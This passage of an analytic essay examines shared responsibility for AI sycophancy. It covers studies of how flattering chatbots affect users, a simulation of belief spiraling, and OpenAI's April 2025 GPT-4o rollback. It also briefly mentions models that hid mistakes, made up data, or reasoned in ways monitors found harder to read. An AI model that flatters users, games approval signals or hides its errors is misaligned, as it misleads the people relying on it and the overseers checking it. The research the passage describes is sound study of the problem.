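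Each company would then answer for all 10 units rather than for its own 3 or 4. If each halved its tilt in response, the total would fall to 5 and the harm would stop. If only the developer responded, users would be no better off, even if it removed its tilt entirely. Floridi therefore adds a condition of common knowledge, under which all the agents know that they are all responsible and know that the others know it. A company has more reason to act if it expects the others to act too.

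Such a default covers a great many people. The data rater who clicked on the friendlier answer is causally relevant, and so is the student who asked a leading question. Kiener also requires an obligation, which might exclude a few of them, but he assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has some obligation to guard against its normal risks. He acknowledges that it isn't practical to make everyone answer and that it seems unjust to single out a few.

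### Who has to change things

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished between contributors without measuring their contributions. She wrote about sweatshops, where the shopper, the brand, the factory owner and the government all help to keep bad conditions going. Buddeberg (2026) explains in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that Young thought a model based on individual liability was incomplete, because people can escape it by saying that they didn't know, that they were working for someone else, or that competition left them powerless. Young's social connection model supplements individual liability with a forward-looking duty. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice must help to change them, whether or not they deserve blame.

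Young thought people's duties vary with how much power they have over the process, how far they are privileged by it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. By the standard of power, the developer has the heaviest duty because it can retrain the model for every deployer at once. This would be true even if its tilt were 3 and another company's were 4. All three companies are privileged if flattered users keep coming back. Users have an interest in honest assessments, and the universities that buy the assistant have collective ability, since they could jointly refuse to renew without seeing test results.

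Young was writing about structural injustice, though, and an overgenerous comment on an essay is not obviously an injustice. The model fits better when a distortion affects particular groups, as with the essay comments that varied with a student's race or disability. Buddeberg explains that Young also expected victims to press for change because they know their situation and have the strongest motive. Users who enjoy the flattery lack that knowledge and motive, so the model can't rely on them as much here.

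Buddeberg combines Young's model with that of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share responsibility for discovering problems and for making sure someone has the job of solving them. This shared responsibility comes before any particular duty, because people can't neglect a task that no one has noticed. In the example, measuring the combined tilt is such a task, and anyone who notices that it isn't being done would have some duty to say so.

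Much of Buddeberg's argument concerns the people who prepare training data in East Africa and South-East Asia, often on very short contracts and for very low pay. Their conditions resemble those in the sweatshops Young discusses. Any who rate chatbot answers may also help produce the flattery, but under Young's standard of power they would have only a small part in correcting it. Buddeberg looks to organized workers and persistent public pressure for most of the change, and concedes that personal interest probably guides many people more than justice does.

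### The case against spreading it

Thompson warns that if everyone is responsible, nobody is likely to do anything. To see how this could happen, suppose a harm costs three companies 3 each. Preventing it requires two of them to remove their tilts, which costs each 2. A company that acts alone spends 2 and still loses 3 to the harm. It gains from acting only if exactly one other company acts too. Two companies could prevent a total loss of 9 by spending 4 between them, but if each company expects the others to do nothing, none will start.

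Adding responsible parties makes the problem worse. If the raters, the user and the university also took equal shares, each share would fall to 1.5, and even a company whose action would certainly prevent the harm would save money by doing nothing. Charging each company the full 9, as a financial version of Floridi's proposal might, would make acting worthwhile for such a company. But acting alone would still achieve nothing, so the companies would need some way to coordinate.

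Spreading responsibility can also protect the party with the most control. Thompson observes that a political leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers few consequences, and that the search for others responsible often ends there. Holding only the organization responsible has a similar effect, since it blames or excuses all members equally. His example is the commission on the September 11, 2001, attacks, which chose not to blame individuals and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination". Thompson argues that reformers could not learn from this which offices to redesign. A developer would benefit similarly if everyone agreed that flattery was a problem for the whole industry.

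Good records don't necessarily help. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, describes a hiring decision made with AI in which the data scientist, the software provider, the recruiter and the compliance officer can each document their own part. An auditor could reconstruct every step, but nobody could answer for the decision as a whole. Heilbrunn concludes that organizations are replacing accountability with auditability. The paper relies on invented cases, so it doesn't establish that this is happening, but it does explain how three companies could each have faultless records of their own tilt of 3 or 4 while none had a record of the total of 10. An overseer of the kind Thompson wants would still need the individual records.

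These objections count more against equal responsibility than against shared responsibility. All three companies can owe users an explanation even if one of them has the main duty to prevent the harm. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent it, so that victims don't bear the cost of bad luck. This also partly answers Kiener's worry about singling people out, because control is not an arbitrary reason for choosing someone.

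The developer is the obvious candidate for the main duty, but removing its own contribution of 4 would still leave a total of 6. It would also have to influence the other companies, for example by requiring tests of the finished product as a condition of access to the model. If the platform or the deployer were better placed to run those tests, that company might have the main duty instead. The companies could argue about their shares of responsibility afterwards, and the student would not have to find out which of them had contributed the 4.

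## What harm does flattery do, and who can measure it?

The example of the three companies was based on the assumption that flattery leads people to make worse decisions. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly by having people discuss personal problems with a chatbot. They have found clear effects after one conversation and small ones after three weeks of regular use. Even smaller effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but few people outside the companies could run a study large enough to detect them.

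### One conversation about a quarrel

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The researchers first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were publicly downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the advice seeker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average.

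The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers in 51% of cases. One writer had hung trash on a tree in a park that had no trash cans. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

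A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that took a clear side, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the statements, so it explicitly approved of about one harmful act in ten. The human answers aren't a perfect standard either, since Reddit readers can be too harsh. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that they wanted to describe how models behave, not to define how they should.

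Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the narrator, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

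| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, after approval rather than disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62% higher) | −1.45 points (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43% higher) | −1.03 points (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

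The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. All of these ratings are about beliefs and intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. The researchers also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person, and found that 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing an apology for a study is closer to actual behaviour than rating one's willingness to apologize, but it is still easier than apologizing in person.

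Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and, in the live chats, were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. They also trusted it more, and often described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. People who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Labels that disclose the use of AI would therefore do little to reduce this influence.

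The researchers compared the flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done, so the difference in results combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. This makes it harder to say how much flattery is to blame. The researchers had considered a neutral version, but people often took neutral replies for approval.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral chatbot, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either the flattering or the neutral version. After one conversation, those who used the flattering version were no more likely to blame the other person and no less likely to consider that person's point of view. Some of the effect in the *Science* study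 may therefore have come from criticism that made people think again. The two studies addressed different questions, so they don't contradict each other, but the harm a company causes by flattering someone depends on what the person would have heard otherwise. A flattering chatbot may make someone less likely to apologize than a frank friend would, but may do very little harm compared with a bland list of perspectives.

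In the main study, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly gave 1,364 participants a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations with it on topics where uncritical support could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. Those with the flattering chatbot were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

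Both differences were about 0.2 standard deviations (an effect size, or $d$, of 0.2), which researchers usually consider small. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional well-being, intellectual humility or how much time people spent with others. They also found no sign that people with agreeable personalities or few social ties were affected more.

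People also felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot and felt that it understood them. When another 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they found it understanding and easy to talk to. Comfort has some value even if it doesn't last, and a person who blames themselves unfairly may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. Some people also have nobody else to ask. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes users who turned to Claude because they could not find or afford a professional.

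Participants in the three-week study were paid and followed a schedule, so their experience differed from ordinary use. Evidence about people who choose how much to use a chatbot is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

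### How agreement can feed on itself

Some people have become convinced of something outlandish after long conversations with a chatbot, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that one group has documented almost 300 such cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. To test whether flattery could do this even to someone who reasons perfectly, they simulated a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

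Suppose this user starts out 50% sure that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one of them. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. The user knows these chances, so each report multiplies the odds in favour of one answer by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which means odds of 99 to 1, the user must hear 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones, since $1.5^{11}$ is only about 86 and $1.5^{12}$ is about 130.

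An impartial chatbot picks one of the two facts at random. Its reports mislead 40% of the time, and the user almost always learns the truth. A flattering chatbot picks the fact that better supports what the user has just said. Even if it never lies, it can give a user who has called vaccines dangerous a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two is misleading, which has a probability of

$$1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%$$

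If the user has called vaccines safe, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only when both available facts are misleading, which happens $0.4^2 = 16\%$ of the time. At the start, when the user is equally likely to call vaccines safe or unsafe, the average rate of misleading facts is 40%, the same as for the impartial chatbot. But a user who happens to hear a few misleading facts early will express doubts more often, and the chatbot will then give them more reasons to doubt.

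Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery. When the chatbot could also invent facts, flattering the user in just 10% of its replies produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial chatbot did. When it flattered in every reply, half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

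Warning users had a similar result. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them could often work out how much it did, and discount its replies. This worked best against heavy flattery, which is easy to spot. When users had been warned, a chatbot that selected which true facts to present did more damage than one that made up facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult, and spends all 100 rounds on one question, so we can't tell from the simulation how many real people are at risk. But it weakens a company's possible defence that the user should have known better, because a user can know about flattery, reason flawlessly and hear nothing false, and still end up misled.

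### Scores that reward different things

A company can also make a model more sycophantic without meaning to. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models on the warmer replies. Errors on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When they trained three of the models the same way on replies rewritten in a cold tone, accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

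The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored lower on one of them. A deployer that retrained a model to sound friendlier and then ran these tests could easily conclude that only its tone had changed. The experiment used older models, and large developers may train for warmth more carefully, but the researchers expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use similar methods.

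Tests designed for sycophancy also have problems. Shapira and colleagues, in their work on in-context updating, measured how often models changed an answer to match a suggestion. Half the suggestions were right and half were wrong.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the same suggestion from a credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

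Opus 5 has a much lower sycophancy score in the first column, but this may partly reflect stubbornness. It ignored most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones, and treated them only slightly differently from the user's own opinion. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also made them less willing to accept good evidence.

Anthropic, which makes both models, described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5, though replies that were too discouraging had become slightly more common. This is compatible with the 78% because Anthropic compared Sonnet 5 with its predecessor on its own tests, while Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Neither result shows how Sonnet 5 would assess a student's draft.

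Reports on the general trend also differ. Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian outlet TechInsider describes Stanford research in which almost half of language models' known weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, while the tendency to agree with users grew stronger. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covers a study in which models at first rejected an obvious falsehood but accepted it after several rounds of pushback. According to one of the universities involved, AI companies have made substantial changes since then.

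*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the confusion to the methods used to measure sycophancy. It covers five, including describing the user to the model, asking "Are you sure?" after an answer, and having a second model judge the replies. These methods measure different things. A model that drops a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" may be deferring to the user, or may have had low confidence in its answer. None of the studies reviewed asked people whether a reply seemed flattering to them.

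### How many people a study needs

Scores describe a model's answers, but finding out what those answers do to people requires comparing groups of people. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. For a trial with two equal groups, these choices give the number of people needed in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

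The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because $d$ is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect size ($d$) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 |

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues had about 400 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect size of 0.2. The three-week study had about 340 per group, enough to detect 0.22 in a simple comparison, although asking the same people repeatedly made some of its results more precise. Its main effects were about 0.2, close to the smallest it could reliably detect. When an effect is this close to the limit, significant results tend to overstate it, because estimates that chance has made too small often fail to reach significance.

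Findings of no effect need the same caution. The three-week study estimated that flattery reduced the time people spent with others by 0.03 standard deviations. With groups of that size, the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction, so the study could have missed a decrease or an increase.

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would be negligible for most people, moving someone in the middle of a group of 100 up or down by about two places. But suppose that 5% of people are so unwilling to admit fault that it damages their relationships, and that flattery shifts everyone 0.05 standard deviations in that direction. If the trait follows a bell curve, the share rises to about 5.5%. Among 100 million users, that would be more than 500,000 additional people.

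Detecting this effect would take 12,800 people, split into two groups. Measuring participants before the trial as well as after it would cut that number by about half if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7. But the trial would need more people if some participants ignore the chatbot they were given or use another one. If only half use the version they receive, the average effect falls to 0.025 and the trial needs 51,200 people. The three-week study paid around $12 an hour plus a $10 bonus for finishing, so the bonuses alone would cost $128,000 for 12,800 people.

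A small firm with 5,000 customers has too few to run such a trial, but a chat service with 100 million users would need only about one in 8,000 of them. The service could give one group a less flattering version and leave the other group's unchanged, so it would not have to make anyone's chatbot more flattering, which would be hard to justify.

### What the logs leave out

Companies already run large trials of this kind to improve their products. But their logs record whether people liked a reply and came back, and flattery did well on both measures in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. An ordinary product test could therefore measure the appeal of flattery precisely but miss its effects outside the chat, such as an apology that someone never made.

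Anthropic's study shows how much a company can learn about flattery from its logs. It took a random sample of 1 million conversations and used a model to find and grade those in which people wanted personal guidance. The rate of sycophancy was high in conversations about relationships and even higher, at 38%, in those about spirituality. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic in conversations where the user pushed back (18% compared with 9%). Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples, and in a stress test on relationship guidance the next version of its Opus model was sycophantic half as often. The company could not be sure that the new examples caused the drop, since other things had changed too.

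Outsiders can't fully check these results, because Anthropic decided what counted as sycophancy and one of its own models did the grading. The company acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. Such interviews would come much closer to measuring harm if they were combined with random assignment, but a company that ran them would create evidence that others could use against it.

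Some harms would go undetected even if a company looked for them. Suppose a writing assistant assesses a million drafts a year, and its flattery leads to an avoidable rejection in one case in a thousand. If conferences accept a quarter of all papers, a trial that compared only acceptance rates would need almost 3 million drafts in each of its two groups, which would take about six years to collect. The company would do better to measure how much less people revise after a flattering reply and how much another revision improves a paper's chances. Even then, it would have to assume that the skipped revisions would have helped as much as the ones people made.

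A lack of published evidence of harm is therefore only weak evidence that flattery is harmless. If the law requires outsiders to prove an effect on people but gives them no right to the companies' data, they will usually fail, as the claimants in Beck's account of air pollution did. They have a much better chance of proving that a model gives sycophantic answers. About 1,600 answers from each of two versions are enough to distinguish a sycophancy rate of 9% from one of 12%, and an outsider with ordinary access to the models can collect them cheaply. However, the test would use invented questions and leave out real users' profiles and deployers' system prompts.

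## How did a flattering model pass its maker's own checks?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people so much. The company had not intended this, and its published rules for its models discouraged flattery. It later explained how it had tested the update and why it had gone ahead.

### Five days in April

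According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality," but many users disagreed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes complaints that ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential."

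OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2, it published a longer account of the training, the tests and the decision to release.

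### How approval gained weight in training

OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The weights of these signals determine what the model learns. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

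A signal can lose its influence even if it keeps scoring answers in the same way. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$$

If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the difference becomes

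$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$$

and training now favours flattery. The primary signal still prefers honesty as much as before, so engineers who examined only that signal would find nothing wrong.

Users' approval also helped OpenAI choose which version to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and tried the most promising ones on some users in an A/B test, which gives different groups different versions and compares the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether it wins that approval by being useful or by flattering people.

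### What each check measured

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it |
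| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy test | Would have measured flattery | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI had no such test, but one might not have stopped the release, because the company used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

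OpenAI tested its finished product, unlike the three companies in the earlier writing assistant example, which each added a tilt. It had all the changes in one model and controlled every check, but none of the checks measured flattery directly. The work was also divided among teams, so all of them could do their jobs well and still let a flattering model through. The product team watched how often people returned, safety staff looked mainly for dangerous misuse, and a team called Model Behavior looked after ChatGPT's tone.

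### The warning and the decision

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a company has less excuse for overruling staff who correctly named the problem than for overruling a vague unease.

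Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximize engagement and knew it was dangerous. The complaint quotes a warning by OpenAI safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The researchers were criticizing the company's priorities, and their warning doesn't show what anyone knew about this update.

OpenAI acknowledges that it chose good test results over its testers' subjective objections, and later called this "the wrong call". It wrote that "we" made the decision, without naming anyone. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report who gave the final approval. Georgetown Law includes this question in its list for AI companies, along with whether the executives responsible for sycophancy are paid according to user growth.

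Dennis Thompson advised looking for a specific failure in cases with many hands, rather than for one person who caused everything. This case has at least two candidates. Whoever decided which tests a model had to pass left out a test for a fault that OpenAI's own rules named. Somebody also decided that the testers' objections were not enough to delay the release. Neither failure required bad intentions, and different people may have been responsible for each.

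### A comparison with Challenger

In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) includes it among several disasters from which AI companies could learn. Rubber seals in the shuttle's rockets could fail in the cold. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching at temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for, but pressures at NASA and its contractor led them to launch anyway.

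OpenAI's testers were free to object but had no power to stop the launch. Kroll and colleagues argue that besides letting people speak, an organization has to agree in advance that a certain kind of concern will be decisive. Otherwise people will argue about it again each time, usually under pressure to proceed. OpenAI had no such rule for an update that "felt" wrong but scored well.

The comparison is limited because the engineers who warned against the shuttle launch could point to a part and a temperature, while OpenAI's testers were making a judgment of taste. OpenAI could also undo its release in about a day. People can reasonably demand less certainty before a reversible decision than before an irreversible one, but being able to reverse a release only helps if somebody notices the fault.

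Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the *Challenger* launch, used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization comes to accept a degraded condition because it has had no immediate visible consequences. This may fit the version OpenAI restored, GG, better than the one it withdrew, HH. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, which dated from late March, was one of them. OpenAI went back to it anyway because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It told the public that GG had "more balanced responses". GG probably was more balanced than HH, but OpenAI was now treating a model that Altman considered too flattering as the standard for balance.

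### Did accountability work?

There is a good case that OpenAI answered for its flattering model. Users complained, and the company began to withdraw the update on the first working day after the rollout, without waiting for a regulator or a court. It accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly, and didn't blame them for liking the wrong answers. It also published details of its release process that it could have kept private, and few industries explain a fault so fully within a week. The programmer Willison (2025) had called the initial explanation "relatively thin", but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

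Critics and users judged the company and could impose some consequences, such as embarrassment and lost customers. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* was harsher than Willison about the initial explanation, calling it "paper thin". This criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to publish a longer account, although its staff also needed time to find out what had happened. But critics could not make OpenAI reveal anything it preferred to leave out. The longer account gives no figures for the A/B test, so readers can't tell whether users preferred HH slightly or overwhelmingly.

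Openness can also create legal risk. The Lines complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and presents it as an admission. If candid explanations regularly become evidence in court, a company that is free to say nothing has a reason to stay silent next time.

The warnings OpenAI received from expert testers and users depended on how blatant the flattery was. People shared the cereal café answer because it was funny. Nobody would share an answer telling a student that a paper's introduction is probably clear enough, since it might be correct. If the April update had only made ChatGPT somewhat more likely to approve of weak drafts, expert testers would have been less likely to sense anything wrong, and users would have had nothing to mock. The A/B test that persuaded OpenAI to launch might still have shown a small preference for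 the new version.

GG is the closest we have to a real example. No public outcry forced OpenAI to withdraw it in March, and after the rollback it again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI eventually addressed the problem in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. But by then it had learned of users' troubling conversations from online reports and emails. Those were extreme cases, of a kind that a slight bias in assessing essays would not produce.

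### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, announce even subtle updates and add sycophancy tests to the release process. The promise to block releases over qualitative warnings comes closest to what Kroll and colleagues recommend. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who can overrule them, so the outcome still depends largely on whoever makes the decision.

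It had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This could help if people tire of flattery, but if they don't, the company will again reward flattery, just over a longer period. Pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

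OpenAI did score its models for sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

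Sycophancy is much less prominent in OpenAI's 2026 system cards, the safety testing reports that accompany its models. The contents list of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, includes health, hallucinations, alignment and bias, but has no section on sycophancy. The main safety and health results in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't include a sycophancy score either. OpenAI may still run the test privately, but readers can't use these results to check whether flattery has increased from one model to the next.

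The cards do report on emotional reliance, which OpenAI began testing in October 2025. In the version of the test used in 2026, simulated users hold long, difficult conversations with the model, and a grader measures the share of its messages that comply with the company's policies. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of its family, scored 95.3%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. The test addresses one of the more serious harms associated with GPT-4o, but a model that consistently discourages unhealthy attachment could still overpraise users' essays.

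GPT-5.6's card also describes tests in which a user suggests an answer to a moral question or a patient proposes a diagnosis. These tests could help measure sycophancy, but OpenAI uses them to check whether someone reading the model's reasoning can tell that the suggestion influenced it. On one set of moral questions, the influence was harder to detect with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, because Sol mentioned the user's suggestion less often.

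OpenAI now has a method that might catch a mild bias before release. The new model rewrites the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations, and another model labels problems in the result. The method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It can estimate rates as low as 8.6 in 100,000 answers, which was the forecast for harassment. Anthropic found flattery in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, and if the rate is anywhere near that, OpenAI could easily collect enough examples. OpenAI would still have to define flattery and check that the grader could recognize it, perhaps by comparing the model's answers to the same conversation with and without the user's hint about the answer they want.

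In September 2026, OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. With it, the company disclosed six incidents involving models that hid mistakes and made up data (Constantin, *Not solved*, 2026; The Irish Times, *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’*, 2026). Such reports suit events that somebody can identify and describe. To report a small increase in a model's approval of weak drafts, OpenAI would first have to compare thousands of answers that each looked acceptable.

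## What happens to responsibility when a model is built into someone else's product?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it had trained the model, ran the chat service and held the logs. The small firm that sells the writing assistant to universities rents its model. If the model starts to flatter students more, the firm can't retrain it and may not learn about the change. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails. It distinguishes responsibility that is spread thinly among teams inside one organization, as it was at OpenAI, from gaps in responsibility between organizations.

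The organizations that contribute models, data, computing power and other parts to an AI product make up its supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart the links between such organizations across the whole industry. They started with 36 large model developers, searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract the relationships described in them. They found about 9,700 organizations in more than 13,000 documents. The result looks more like a web than a chain, because many companies both buy from and sell to others, and data from a product's users can flow back to improve the model.

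A student couldn't use even a map this large to find out who had shaped a particular answer. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals and that their coverage is best around large developers, so the map could easily leave out a small firm's arrangement with its cloud host. Each link also shows only that one organization supplies another, not what either did to the model's behaviour.

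### Who knows, and who can act

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, trace the problem to the way companies now build software, by assembling services that other companies run. A writing assistant, for example, sends a student's draft to the provider's servers and gets an answer back, while the provider keeps control of the model. Their examples include copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3 and exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. A deployer may need the provider for its whole product, but the provider would lose little if one customer left, so a small deployer has little leverage to get more information about a model.

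*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for firms such as banks, which must answer to regulators for the AI they use. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such firms, funded the research. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and the bank may know nothing about those weaknesses.

Sometimes a supplier knows about a risk and keeps it confidential. The writing assistant's developer may have found that its model flatters nervous users more than confident ones, and not want to publicize it. The firm could use its contract to ask for test results beyond what the law makes developers disclose, but it would have to know which results to ask for, and the developer would have to understand why they mattered. In other cases the supplier has created a risk without realizing it, so it has nothing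 to disclose.

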